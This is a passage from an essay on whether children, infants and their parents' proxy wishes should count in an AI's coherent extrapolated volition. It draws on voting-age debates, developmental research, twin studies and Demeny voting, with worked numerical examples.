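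Someone who fully understood how elections work but couldn't choose between the candidates would score four and pass, even though the standard requires the ability to choose.

Munn answers four objections that the philosopher David Archard collected: such tests are expensive, open to abuse, culturally biased, and liable to permanently exclude some people. His main defence is that this test can only add voters, whereas the literacy tests that American states once used kept black citizens from voting. Schools could give the test cheaply, and a child who cheated would gain little, since they would be old enough to vote within a few years anyway. Munn wouldn't mind if wealthy schools coached their pupils to pass, because a pupil who has learned what voting is has the capacity, however they learned it.

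His reply about permanent exclusion works better for the young. A 12-year-old who fails will get the vote on a later birthday, but a disabled adult whom the law already excludes has no such birthday to wait for. Munn's scheme would leave that adult no worse off than before. It would also go on treating people with the same abilities differently, since an adult who thinks television presenters pick the governor would keep her vote while a ten-year-old who thought so would have to wait. *Defining and Assessing Capacity to Vote* (2007) likewise wants any limit based on incapacity to be narrow, and puts more emphasis on helping people to vote than on screening them. (Disability law has since gone further in this direction.)

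### Interests without competence

Others would drop the competence condition. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Youth suffrage is disability justice* (2024) argues that young people and disabled people are denied the vote for the same reason, a perceived lack of mental capacity, so defending the exclusion of either group puts the other at risk. The childhood scholar John Wall holds that having political interests is enough to qualify for a vote. He thinks everyone has such interests from birth and should therefore have a vote from birth, cast by an adult proxy until the child wants to take over.

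The political theorist David Runciman would let children vote from the age of six. As Weinstock reports it, he argues that ageing societies have so many older voters that young people keep losing elections, and that young people's disaffection endangers democracy. Runciman stops at six because a younger child could vote only through a parent, which would in effect give parents extra votes. He requires six-year-olds to cast the vote themselves, but not to judge policy well.

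Amy's case is easy for an interest-based view, since she plainly has an interest in playgrounds. But Mill's point still has some force against this view. A person's interest in a decision explains why others should take her into account, but not why she should have power over them. A patient has a greater interest in her operation than anyone else, but that doesn't qualify her to perform it. Wall could reply that voting is less like performing the operation than like consenting to it. We let patients refuse surgery without knowing how to perform it because the decision is about their own lives, although an election is also about other people's lives.

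### What the evidence shows about teenagers

Hamilton defines electoral competence as an adult-like ability to take in information, process it, and make and justify a decision. She concludes from research in developmental psychology and neuroscience that adolescents reliably have this ability by 15 or 16. They perform much worse when stressed, hurried or under pressure from their friends. Hamilton believes adolescents can vote competently because a voter has weeks to think and marks the ballot in private.

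Three well-known studies fit her account. In 1982, Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell asked 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 or 21 to choose treatments for imaginary medical problems. The 14-year-olds did about as well as the adults at understanding and reasoning. The nine-year-olds did worse at both but tended to choose the same sensible treatments. Grace Icenogle and colleagues (2019) tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries and found that performance on basic thinking tasks reached adult levels at around 16, while self-restraint kept developing after 18. In a 2005 experiment, Margo Gardner and Laurence Steinberg had 306 people play a driving game either alone or with two peers present. Teenagers took many more risks when peers were present, while the behavior of adults over 24 barely changed.

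None of these experiments involved an election, but Austria has allowed 16-year-olds to vote in national elections since 2007. Markus Wagner and colleagues (2012) used a survey of about 800 Austrians around the 2009 European election to compare people's political positions with those of the parties they preferred. Under-18s chose parties that matched their views about as well as older people did, though they were less likely to say they would vote. In Norway, however, when 20 municipalities let 16- and 17-year-olds vote in the 2011 local elections, Johannes Bergh found that they were less politically mature than people over 18, and that having the vote did not change this.

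Turnout is easier to measure. Using official electoral records, Eva Zeglovits and Julian Aichholzer (2014) found that about 64% of 16- and 17-year-olds voted in Vienna's 2010 election, compared with 56% of those aged 18 to 20. In an Electoral Commission survey after Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, 75% of 16- and 17-year-olds said they had voted, compared with 54% of those aged 18 to 24, although people tend to overreport voting. The Electoral Reform Society, which campaigns for votes at 16, reports in its *Briefing on Votes at 16* (2026) that people in Austria, Scotland and Germany who got the vote at 16 or 17 were also more likely to keep voting into their twenties than those who first voted at 18. It suggests this is because 16-year-olds mostly live at home and go to school, while many 18-year-olds have just moved away. These findings are evidence about habits rather than judgment,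 since a person can vote in every election without understanding any of them.

The UK is now deciding whether to follow Austria. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) says the Representation of the People Bill would lower the voting age to 16 for all UK elections and let people register from 14. Scotland and Wales already allow 16-year-olds to vote in their devolved elections. The bill reached the House of Lords in September 2026. UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026) lists the peers' amendments, including proposals to keep the age at 18 for the House of Commons, set it at 17, or hold a referendum on the change. Llewelyn's *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age* (2026) reports the charge that ministers were "gerrymandering the franchise". *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026),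 by BOVF, a group that represents British voters abroad, reports that the bill was still in committee on 24 November, with further stages to pass before it could become law.

The ministry argues mostly from young people's interests. Government decisions will affect them for their entire lives, so it is only fair that they should vote. But that applies even more strongly to a six-year-old, who has longer to live with the results. To explain why the line should be at 16, the ministry would need something like Hamilton's evidence about competence. The peers who tabled the amendment for 17 wrote that they wanted to probe why the government had chosen 16.

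### When the procedure supplies the knowledge

These writers were discussing elections, so applying their arguments to extrapolation is an inference. In an election, people vote with the knowledge they already have. Dahl excluded the eight-year-old because she wasn't enlightened enough, but extrapolation is supposed to enlighten her.

The extrapolation would have to educate adults as well as children, because nobody alive knows enough to choose the background rules for a world with superintelligence. An economics professor and her eight-year-old daughter would both need a very long education first, and what the professor already knows would be only a small part of it. If people had to be competent before the extrapolation began, it would have to exclude almost everyone.

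Weinstock's comparison with lawyers supports the same conclusion. The law is too complicated for most people to understand, but we don't take away their legal rights. Instead, they can rely on lawyers, whom he calls a "social technology" for reconciling people's rights with their ignorance. He asks why we shouldn't look for something similar in politics before denying anyone a vote. If extrapolation worked, it would be a far more powerful technology of this kind.

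The same condition applies to Mráz's principle. If extrapolation raised everyone's judgment to a high level, adding more than two billion minors wouldn't make the group less competent, so his reason for excluding them would no longer apply. If extrapolation worked well on adults but poorly on small children, that reason would still partly apply.

López-Guerra's franchise capacity test doesn't transfer easily to CEV either. The nine-year-old is hurt on election day partly because she watches others do something she isn't allowed to do, but nobody votes in CEV. It matters much more whether the result reflects her values. A baby can't value being included but might have to live under that result for a century, so the test seems too narrow for deciding who has standing.

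One objection to including young children survives, which is that their will may be unformed. A lawyer can supply all the legal knowledge a client lacks, but still needs the client's instructions. If the client has no idea what she wants, a lawyer who goes ahead is acting on somebody else's wishes. *Why Children Should be Allowed to Vote* quotes Robert Goodin and Diane Gibson, who treat two problems as one when they write of the very young: "Their will is unformed or deformed, their judgment deficient or impaired." Extrapolation could repair deficient judgment, but it could form an unformed will only by choosing the experiences that shape it, and its designers would then be choosing much of what the person ends up wanting.

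Mráz raises a similar worry about elections. He thinks political equality gives some reason to exclude people who can't form an independent judgment, because their votes would express someone else's will, though his standard of independence allows for a lot of help from others. A parent might tell a child which box to tick, but whoever chose the upbringing to simulate in an extrapolation could influence children much more deeply, and far more of them at once.

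This objection excludes far fewer people than the competence argument does. Amy doesn't understand taxation, but she wants to play with Jenny and is starting to tell right from wrong. Chris loves his parents and wishes they could rest. These are real wants, and an extrapolation could keep them while correcting everything else, as it does with Fred's wish for the diamond. In Munn's test, the AI could answer the questions about how elections work on anyone's behalf, but to work out which candidate a person prefers, it would need to start from something the person wants. Most children have wants it could use long before they are 16. A newborn, who prefers warmth to cold and her mother's voice to a stranger's, may not have enough.

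## What is there to extrapolate in an infant?

A six-month-old wants milk, warmth and familiar faces. She has no wish to grow up, because she doesn't know that she can. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky considers what could happen if an AI worked from her mind alone, giving her more knowledge and intelligence while staying faithful to what she already wanted. It might produce a "super-infant", a very powerful mind that never became a human adult. He argues that genes and parents, rather than anything in the infant's own psychology, set the course towards adulthood.

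Fred's hope of becoming someone who didn't hate gave the extrapolation a direction, but the baby has no such hope. In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), the philosopher Tamar Schapiro compares infants to what Harry Frankfurt called "wantons", creatures that have desires but no desires about which of their desires to act on. An AI could tell a wanton more facts and speed up its thinking, but it couldn't make the wanton more the person it wished to be, because a wanton has no such wish. Yudkowsky writes that an extrapolation has to start from someone's current self, and a newborn has hardly any self to start from.

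The super-infant comes from extrapolating each person separately. CEV's requirement that people grow up together might avoid this, since among other people the baby would presumably learn to talk and start to care what they thought of her.

### Should a super-infant have to grow up?

Yudkowsky doesn't think the moral answer is obvious. A civilisation in the thirty-second century might let super-infants go their own way, since it would already contain far stranger minds. Or humanity might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require anyone outside that range to grow into it. A six-year-old, for example, would have to become an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to be next.

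Yudkowsky thinks that pulling infants off the path to becoming human would be "following philosophy off a cliff", but he uses the case mainly to argue against an AI that extrapolates each individual separately and grants each their own wish. Such an AI would ignore everything outside the infant unless the infant's own extrapolated volition was for it to look, so its designers would have chosen the first answer without meaning to. They also couldn't undo the choice. An AI following humanity's combined volition could switch to an individual system if that volition favoured it, but an AI following separate volitions would have no way to change the rules that apply to all of them. He therefore prefers to start with the combined version. If most people's extrapolated volitions favour leaving infants alone, he says, they can correct his mistake with no harm done.

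This doesn't entirely postpone the choice. If infants are among the people whose volitions the AI combines, it must first extrapolate the infants, either as super-infants or as people who grew up. The practical risk is small for the youngest, because babies under one are less than 2% of living people and everyone else could outvote them. But the designers would still have to decide what counting a baby means before any vote.

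Requiring the extrapolation to include growing up also needs a justification beyond biology. A young man's genes may ensure that he goes bald, but that doesn't mean he wants to be bald. Why, then, should a baby's genetic tendency to become an adult count as part of her will? One answer is that she has to grow up to have a will at all, whereas the young man already has one and can object to losing his hair.

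### The present baby and the future adult

An AI could try to extrapolate the mind the infant has now, the adult she will probably become, or the range of adults she could become.

An infant's present mind contains real wants, such as being fed and not being in pain. But Schapiro points out that infants have no settled opinions about how others should look after them. She writes that with "no will to be opposed", there is no meaningful difference between offering a baby help and imposing it. A two-year-old, by contrast, can make it very clear that she prefers sandals to gym shoes. So if the AI used only a newborn's present mind, giving her standing would add little if adults already cared about her.

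The adult an infant would probably become would have many more views to extrapolate. Yudkowsky describes the ideal extrapolation as something like giving a person new knowledge and seeing what they would think after growing up for another fifty years. Applied to a baby girl, this would produce a middle-aged woman with opinions on many subjects, but it is unclear whether those opinions would be the baby's.

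*Utilitarianism and Interests* sets out the traditional view that people have a special reason to care about their own future well-being because the future person will be them. On that view, the woman's interests already belong to the baby. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that the strength of such an interest depends on how closely the earlier and later minds are connected, for example by memories and intentions. A newborn has almost no such connections to her 50-year-old self. Even on the traditional view, the baby would be the same person as whichever woman she became, so the AI couldn't use identity to decide which woman to consult.

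Being entitled to something later also doesn't make someone entitled to it now. The philosopher Joel Feinberg observed that in 1930, when Jimmy Carter was six, he was a potential president of the United States, but this gave him no authority over the army or navy.

### Keeping the future open

Feinberg nevertheless thought that the rights a child will have as an adult could limit what others may do to her now. In a 1980 essay he argued that children have "rights-in-trust", which adults must save for them until they can use them. In his main example, which Joseph Millum quotes in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), a two-month-old can't walk down a public pavement, but someone who cut off her legs would violate in advance her right to do so. Feinberg called these rights together the child's right to an open future. He compared the adults responsible to trustees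 who, according to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), protect the child's rights partly against the child herself.

This suggests that the AI shouldn't pick one future adult and obey her. It should protect the range of adults the infant could become. But how wide does the range have to be? Millum distinguishes three readings:

- On the strong reading, every option that an autonomous adult might permissibly choose must stay open, as far as that is feasible.
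- On the moderate reading, the adult must have some reasonable set of skills and options.
- On the weak reading, the child must be able to develop the capacity to run her own life.

The strong reading is very hard to satisfy, because a child can't spend the same hour practicing the violin and learning Mandarin. Most philosophers who cite Feinberg adopt the moderate reading. Millum objects that Feinberg gives no method for deciding which options belong in the set, so other moral views have to settle that. He also thinks the example of the legs is misleading. Cutting them off would be wrong even if the child were never going to walk, because she already has a right not to be maimed.

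Millum's other objection is that respect for autonomy concerns what people decide now. If Amitabh refused to lend Bailu his pen yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow, but agrees today, she may borrow it. An infant has no autonomy yet, so there is none to respect. The objection would also count against CEV for adults, since CEV overrides what people say today in favour of what they would say later. Yudkowsky can reply that an adult's later view grows out of something the person already wants, but he can't say this about a newborn's eventual views on religion.

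Schapiro thinks adult authority over children is justified because their choices aren't yet fully their own, whether or not they choose well. A friend with severe depression may be "not herself" when she quits a job she loves, and in a similar sense a child is not yet herself. Schapiro asks why children shouldn't be left to their instincts, if instinct and adult rule are both alien to them. She answers that adult rule is better only if adults make it so, by protecting children's interests and helping them become able to govern themselves. By this standard, a super-infant would be in a bad position, still ruled by instinct but with far more power to act on it.

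Gheaus (2015), in *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children*, places Schapiro in a tradition going back to Aristotle that sees children as unfinished adults. Critics object that if childhood is only a predicament, as on this view, turning a baby into an adult overnight would seem to be a favour to her. A superintelligent AI might be able to do this, and extrapolating the baby's values models a similar change without making it.

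### How much of an adult's outlook is predictable at birth?

The range of possible adults would matter less if a newborn's genes and home largely determined her later values. Most of the relevant evidence concerns political attitudes. Researchers compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. They attribute any extra similarity between identical twins to genes.

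*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* collects results from conservatism questionnaires. In a large Australian sample, identical twins' scores correlated at 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. Heritability, the share of the differences between people that is associated with differences in their genes, was 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women in a large Virginia study, and 0.56 among twins who grew up apart.

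These numbers predict one person's views less well than they seem to. With a correlation of 0.6, and on the usual statistical assumptions, someone whose identical twin is more conservative than average will also be more conservative than average about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Knowing exactly how the twins' shared genes and upbringing affected them would raise this only to about 78%. Some of the remaining error is noise in the questionnaires. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites an earlier German study that corrected for this noise and found a correlation of 0.88 for authoritarianism, which would raise the two figures to about 84% and 89%.

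The genetic share may also take a long time to appear. Lindon Eaves and colleagues studied twins aged 9 to 75 and found no sign of genetic influence on conservatism before age 20, but clear signs afterwards. *On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* gives a likely reason. Teenagers mostly live in surroundings their parents chose, while young adults can seek out ones that suit their dispositions.

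Kandler and colleagues tested this idea on 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They measured how much the twins valued obedience and convention, and how far they wanted some social groups to rank above others. They expected the genetic share to grow with age, but found no significant difference between the age groups. Attitudes to obedience and convention did show a growing influence that twins shared with each other but not with their other siblings, perhaps from having the same friends. These results make the threshold at 20 look less certain, although the study may have missed a real change because it had only four questions for each attitude and compared different people at each age.

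Studies that follow people over time show that their views start to settle early. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports that political values in adolescence strongly predict those in young adulthood, although they change more over that period than adults' values do. *An Exploration of the Differential Effects of Parents' Authoritarianism Dimensions* cites research on three generations of families in which parents strongly and directly influenced their children's political learning, and other work in which parenting style affected children's ideology.

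None of these researchers measured the values of infants. Twin studies can also help explain why people in one society differ from each other, but they reveal little about why a whole society holds the views it does. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Genes can't have changed much in 63 years, so a baby's eventual view on this question depended far more on when she was born than on her DNA. An AI extrapolating her values from a perfect knowledge of her genome would still need to assume a society for her to grow up in.

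### A hundred newborns

Suppose an island has 100 newborns. Each has a 60% chance of growing up to hold value A (children should obey their elders) and a 40% chance of growing up to hold value B (children should question their elders). The island also has 100 adults, of whom 30 hold A and 70 hold B. Everyone counts equally and the value with the larger total wins, a simpler rule than CEV's own.

| How the AI treats the newborns | Newborns for A | Newborns for B | Result with the adults |
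|---|---|---|---|
| Take the likeliest adult | 100 | 0 | A wins, 130 to 70 |
| Split each voice by its chances | 60 | 40 | B wins, 110 to 90 |
| Count only what holds on both paths | 0 | 0 | B wins, 70 to 30 |
| Wait | Not yet known | Not yet known | No decision yet |

Counting each child as the adult they are most likely to become gives the worst forecast, because the AI counts all 100 for A even though about 40 would grow up to hold B. A small error can also reverse the result. If a slightly different assumption about schools lowered the chance of A from 60% to 49%, the AI would count all 100 newborns against A instead of for it.

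Splitting each child's voice 60 to 40 between A and B matches the number of supporters one should expect for each view. If 100 children develop independently, the number who end up holding A will fall between 50 and 70 more than 95% of the time, and with millions of babies the share would be almost exactly 60%. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that an AI might reliably predict how far a whole population would agree even when it couldn't predict any one person's view. But the children may not develop independently. There might be a 60% chance that a religious revival will lead them all to A, and a 40% chance that it won't happen and they will all hold B. In that case, a 60 to 40 split could never occur, because the children would all hold the same view.

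Counting only what holds on both paths avoids favoring A or B. It still gives the newborns a full say on anything they would want as adults whichever path they took, such as having had enough to eat and having learned to talk. This comes close to Feinberg's idea on its weaker readings. But the island's present adults then decide everything on which the paths differ, and they choose B even though most of the babies would probably have preferred A.

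Waiting lets the children state their own values. But adults have to raise them in the meantime, and if the 70 who hold B run the schools, the chance of A may not stay at 60%. More babies will also be born before these children turn 18, so an AI that waited for every infant to grow up would never finish.

CEV's treatment of spread combines parts of the last three methods. Yudkowsky wants the AI to extrapolate a range of possibilities rather than a single answer, and to leave options open and wait for people to decide where humanity's course is unpredictable. Spread also weakens demands for action more than it weakens warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the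 cheesecakes that exist.

On the island, the newborns would therefore add little to the case for promoting A. They would add much more to the case against a permanent rule that made either A or B impossible, since many of them might grow up to regret it. An unformed will would mostly hold the AI back from acting, though even that isn't guaranteed, since the AI's starting program might not include these rules. Holding back is little help with choices that can't wait, such as whether to let parents alter their babies' minds this year.

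### Who chooses the childhood?

The figure of 60% was made up, but in a real extrapolation it would depend on an assumed upbringing. For example, a girl born last week to an Amish family in Ohio will probably leave school at about 14, as Amish children usually do. The US Supreme Court upheld Amish parents' right to take their children out of school in 1972, in a case Feinberg discusses. She will probably also join the church as an adult, as most children who grow up Amish do. If she grew up in a secular family in Chicago instead, she almost certainly wouldn't join. Either way, she would probably be glad of the childhood she had, so asking her as an adult can't settle which childhood the AI should assume.

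The obvious choice is the one she will actually have. But the AI is going to change the world she grows up in, partly on the basis of what it concludes about her. Yudkowsky notices a general version of this problem and says he is still considering how to stop it from becoming an infinite recursion. The AI could instead assume the childhood she would have had if nobody had built it. Her parents' outlook would then shape hers, and a couple with eight children would have far more influence on the result than a couple with none. (Letting parents speak for their children openly would raise a similar problem.)

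Averaging over many childhoods would avoid relying on one family, but someone would have to choose the weights. An average over the homes that exist today would mostly reflect today's adults. Weighting every possible home equally would count cults and orphanages as much as any other home.

The child would have some part in the process herself. PLATO's *What is a child* summarises Schapiro's proposal that children become their own people partly through play, by trying on different selves. A good simulation would have to allow this, and by the age of three the girl would be making some of the choices, though only among the games, stories and playmates that somebody had provided.

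CEV leaves out some influences on adults according to their own wishes, as when Fred would rather not have his hatred count. The newborn has no such wishes, so somebody else has to choose which influences to leave out. Feinberg and Schapiro would both rule out a childhood that left her unable to run her own life. That excludes growing up in the cult, but it might not be enough to choose between a childhood in Ohio and one in Chicago.

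## Should parents' wishes stand in for their children's?

Parents already decide where a baby lives, what she eats and which religion, if any, she grows up in. An AI that can't tell what a baby wants could therefore turn to her parents. It could leave children out of the extrapolation base and rely on their parents to care about them, or give parents extra weight to use on their children's behalf.

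Baum thinks relying on parents might nearly be enough, counting what they do for children through governments and community groups as well as at home. He says this in passing, just after noting that leaving children out is arguably unfair in itself.

The demographer Paul Demeny made the best-known proposal for giving parents extra weight in 1986, at the end of an article about countries with low birth rates: "let custodial parents exercise the children's voting rights until they come of age." According to the Library of Congress' *Family Voting as a Solution to Low Fertility* (2018), people have discussed versions of the idea since the mid-19th century, but it is now often called Demeny voting. The economists Bonatti and Lorenzetti report that Demeny wanted politics to respond more to the interests of the young and saw the change as part of a policy to raise the birth rate.

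### Extra votes or extra people?

In *Give Parents the Vote*, the American law professors Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) defend Demeny voting in detail. They argue that children are citizens who have to obey the law and are owed the government's protection. Incompetence, the usual reason for denying them a vote, doesn't end anyone's citizenship. A man in a coma can't vote, but he is still a citizen. Parents already act for children who need to sue someone or consent to surgery, and Kleinfeld and Sachs would let them vote for their children too.

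They also think that leaving someone out is wrong even if it doesn't change the result. Suppose a software fault deleted the ballot of everyone whose Social Security number ended in four. The deleted ballots would be a random tenth, so the same candidates would probably win, but the excluded voters could still demand a repair. If that is right, children could object to Baum's arrangement even if their parents cared about them perfectly.

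About 23% of American citizens are children and 19% are parents living with a child under 18. The other 58% include people whose children have grown up. A senator deciding whether to tax imported baby formula can ignore the children and weigh those parents' votes against everyone else's. States count children when they draw electoral districts, but this only adds to the power of the adults who live near them.

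Under Kleinfeld and Sachs's proposal, each child would have one vote, which her parents would share. A single mother with one child would cast two votes, and a couple with one child would cast one and a half each. Parents who disagreed could use their halves to support different candidates. The proposal would give the same power to court-appointed guardians of adults who can't vote because of mental incapacity.

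The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg objects that extra votes for families undermine the political rights of people who choose not to have children. Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that a family of six contains more people than a family of two, and that childless voters have no right to win just because the children on the other side aren't counted. They don't claim that parents are wiser or more invested in the country than other people. J.D. Vance, before he became vice president, argued that parents should have more votes because they have a greater stake in the country.

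Fishkin (2025), in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, doubts that the two arguments differ much in practice. A single parent of five would have six votes and a married parent of two would have two, but the single parent is hardly three times as good a judge of what the community needs. This wouldn't matter if she were really representing her five children, but Fishkin thinks she would mostly vote for her own idea of the public good, as everyone else does.

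### How much would parents have to care?

To test Baum's suggestion with the American figures, suppose that out of 100 people, 23 are children, 19 are parents and 58 are neither. A measure would benefit each child by 3 units and harm each of the 58 by 1 unit, but would not affect the parents themselves. If everyone counts directly, the children's gain of 69 outweighs the others' loss of 58.

If the children don't count, their gain matters only as far as their parents adopt it as their own. If the parents adopt a fraction *f* of it, the measure passes only if 69*f* is greater than 58, so *f* has to exceed about 0.84.

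| How the children's gain enters | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 69 | 58 | Passes |
| Parents pass on 90% | 62.1 | 58 | Passes |
| Parents pass on 80% | 55.2 | 58 | Fails |
| Parents pass on half | 34.5 | 58 | Fails |

The measure would fail even if parents were very devoted and counted their children's gains 80% as much as their own. If each child stood to gain 10 units rather than 3, parents would need to count those gains only about a quarter as much as their own for the measure to pass. Relying on parents therefore protects children from disasters better than from ordinary unfairness.

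Parents also have to know what is good for their children. Suppose all 19 pass on their children's full stake, but two of them mistakenly believe the measure is harmful and oppose it just as strongly. If the children are spread evenly among the parents, support falls to about 54 and the measure fails. Parents do disagree about what is good for children. Kleinfeld and Sachs blame children's political weakness for the long school closures during the COVID pandemic, but Fishkin points out that the main conflict was among parents. White parents tended to want schools to reopen quickly, while Black and Hispanic parents tended to want teaching to stay remote.

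But parents aren't the only people who care about children. Fishkin mentions voters who have children in their extended families or work in schools. If the 58 others together took on a tenth of the children's gain, the parents would need to pass on only about 74% of it.

Demeny voting alone wouldn't be enough to pass the measure. The parents would have 42 votes, 19 of their own and 23 for their children, against 58. A ballot records which side someone is on but not how much they stand to gain. Demeny voting would still help the parents, who would need to win over 9 of the 58 others for a majority, compared with 20 under the present rules.

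CEV's rule is more complex than this simple sum because it also accounts for muddle and spread. Extrapolation could change how fully the parents' wishes reflect their children's stake. The two mistaken parents would presumably learn what the measure did, but a father who knew exactly what his daughter stood to gain might still care about it less than she would.

There is little evidence about how parents would use proxy votes. *Give Young Adults the Vote* (Stephanopoulos, 2025) describes an experiment in which Yoshio Kamijo, Teruyuki Tamura and Yoichi Hizen gave parents money and had them vote on how much of the total to donate to groups working on causes such as education and the environment. Parents of children under the voting age voted to give less when they also had proxy votes for their children than when they had only their own. This counts against the hope that a proxy vote makes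 parents think more about the future their children will live in. It doesn't show that the parents cared little about their children, because they may have wanted to keep the money for their families.

### Speaking for a child's interests or for her values

A proxy can pursue what is good for a child or what the child herself would want. Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) choose the child's interests in *What Is Voting For?*, a reply to their critics. They think a competent adult's preferences are usually the best evidence of what is good for that adult, but a child may want three desserts and refuse an injection. For a child to have standing in CEV, a proxy would have to represent her values as well.

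Parents are imperfect guides to their children's values. Stephanopoulos cites surveys from 2018 in which 48% of American teenagers said same-sex marriage was good for society, compared with 33% of Generation X, the generation of the typical parent of a minor at the time. These surveys didn't match teenagers with their own parents. In a 2023 poll that asked teenagers to compare themselves with their parents, 23% said they were more liberal, 14% said they were more conservative, and more than 60% said neither. Many parents might therefore represent their teenagers' politics fairly well.

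Stephanopoulos would give children's votes to people aged 18 to 29 rather than to parents, because their views are closer to teenagers'. Each young adult would get about 1.7 extra votes in an average neighbourhood. Kleinfeld and Sachs object that a vote is a judgment about what is best now, and that nobody gives older people extra votes to predict what today's adults will think when they are old. This objection is much weaker against CEV, which depends on such predictions.

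A superintelligent AI would also weaken one of the main reasons for choosing parents. Kleinfeld and Sachs say that parents know their own children better than strangers do. Stephanopoulos replies that working out anyone's political interests would take omniscience. An AI powerful enough to carry out CEV should come much closer to that than any legislature, and it could find out that a boy has asthma without his mother's help. Her special claim would then depend more on her authority over how he should turn out than on what she knows about him.

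Many critics think this authority is the main problem. Rehfeld (2011), in *The Child as Democratic Citizen*, holds that children lack the political maturity required for full citizenship. But he doesn't think proxy votes would improve children's political rights, because parents could use the votes to protect whatever they wanted. He predicts that any benefits to children would be smaller than new benefits to people aged 30 to 50 that were unrelated to children. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that childless voters are at least as selfish as parents, so the present system should already favour adults at children's expense. Rehfeld discusses other ways to include children in politics, such as giving them fractions of a vote.

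Kleinfeld and Sachs admit that this objection is hardest to answer when it concerns moral outlooks. A young child has no view about whether a war is just, so a mother who votes against the war on her son's behalf seems to be counting her own view twice. They reply that the son's most basic interest is in being raised well, and that somebody else has to decide what this means, because it involves deciding whether he should become someone different from who he is now. When his mother votes for the kind of society she wants him to grow up in, she is acting for him, even if she would vote the same way for herself.

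This answer works better for an election than for an extrapolation. It explains why someone has to choose a direction for a child who can't choose one, which was also the difficulty with extrapolating a newborn. But although it justifies a mother's decisions about her son's upbringing, it doesn't make her opinions his, and CEV is supposed to count his opinions.

### How family size becomes weight

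If an AI used parents' values in place of their children's, it would count the parents' values once for every child. Suppose 10 couples in a village follow a strict creed and have eight children each, while 30 couples follow a relaxed creed and have one child each. Suppose also that 40% of the children from strict families would grow up to prefer the relaxed creed, and that every child from a relaxed family would keep it.

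| Who counts | Strict | Relaxed | Strict share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Adults, with parents' values copied for each child | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| Adults, and children as they would grow up | 68 | 122 | 36% |

Copying parents' values to their children gives the strict parents a majority, though they are only a quarter of the adults. Each strict parent counts as five people and each relaxed parent as one and a half. Leaving the children out gives the strict creed too little weight, but copying gives it far too much, and 32 of the children are counted in favor of a creed they would reject. Copying also gives couples who care about the result a reason to have another child.

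In CEV the AI would extrapolate the parents' values too. If the strict couples would give up their creed once they knew more and had thought for longer, copying their extrapolated values for their children would do no harm. But if parents and children would all end up agreeing, copying would be unnecessary. It changes the result only where the disagreement would last, and there it always favours the parents' side.

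One could limit parents' extra influence by counting only what they want for their own children. A parent of eight could then express wishes for each child without gaining eight more votes on how strangers should live. But Kleinfeld and Sachs show that wishes for a child would be hard to separate from wishes for everyone else. For her child's sake, a parent may want her country to fight only just wars, or want the shops near his school to stop selling addictive products. If she thinks the whole world is part of his upbringing, her wishes for him will cover nearly everything.

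### Orphans and children who would leave the faith

Orphans are a problem for both ways of relying on parents. Baum's remark offers them very little if they have nobody to care about them. Under the proposal in *Give Parents the Vote*, children with no legal parent would have no proxy vote. Kleinfeld and Sachs fear that if courts appointed people just to vote for these children, political parties would compete to control the appointments, and the head of a chain of orphanages might cast thousands of votes. They wouldn't let foster parents vote on orphans' behalf either. They expect orphans to benefit from other parents' votes, since all children need good schools, and they say the underlying unfairness is that orphans lack parents, which the state didn't cause.

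Other people's parents can represent an orphan's interests where she needs what their children need. They are less likely to help with adoption rules or how institutions treat children. They can represent her values only by coincidence. If a six-year-old orphan wants to stay with her brother, an AI could extrapolate that wish, which is no less hers because her parents are dead. Kleinfeld and Sachs have practical reasons for refusing her a proxy in an election, but an AI that could work from her own wishes wouldn't need to appoint a proxy who might take a bribe.

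Children of very young parents have a similar problem. If minors have no standing, a 16-year-old mother has no influence to use on her baby's behalf, and both depend on the baby's grandparents or on strangers.

Parents in the strict families may love their children a great deal, but they would use the children's weight to support a creed the children would reject. Kleinfeld and Sachs discuss a boy whose mother makes him attend religious services although, on a sound forecast, he will probably leave the faith. The law lets her do this, they write, because he has a right to the moral upbringing she has chosen. Many people would accept this because he can leave when he grows up. For the same reason, Kleinfeld and Sachs see no deep injustice in making a teenager wait until 18 to vote against her parents' candidate.

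If an AI used the mother's creed to help set lasting rules for the world, the waiting might never end. One of their own arguments would then count against using parents' wishes. They refuse proxy votes to foster parents partly because fostering is temporary, while a vote should serve a child's permanent interests. A mother's authority over her son also ends, after about 18 years, and he might live under the AI's rules for another 70.

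Their argument for proxies also depends on children being unable to vote well themselves. If a magic pill could give children an adult's maturity and experience for a few hours on election day, they write, there would be little reason to stop children from taking it and voting. Extrapolation is meant to have a similar effect. If it worked for a child, their own reasoning would favour counting that child directly rather than through a proxy, though it might not work for a newborn.

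Wall's "proxy-claim" vote handles this difference between younger and older children better than Demeny's proposal, because a child can take over the vote from her parent when she wants to. A ten-year-old who disagreed with her mother could claim the vote and cast it herself. Kleinfeld and Sachs would let a parent cast a separate ballot that followed her child's wishes, but they would leave that choice to the parent.

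An AI could apply the same rule one subject at a time, starting from a child's own wishes where she had any and turning to her parents' only where she had none. If a nine-year-old already hated her family's religion, the AI would use her own wishes on religion, but perhaps her parents' on taxes. A newborn would have no wishes on either subject, but most of the adults she might become would probably want their own views to count, rather than have their parents' views counted twice. Her parents could still speak for what she needed while growing up, such as food, safety and care.

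## How can adults with lifelong cognitive impairment be counted?

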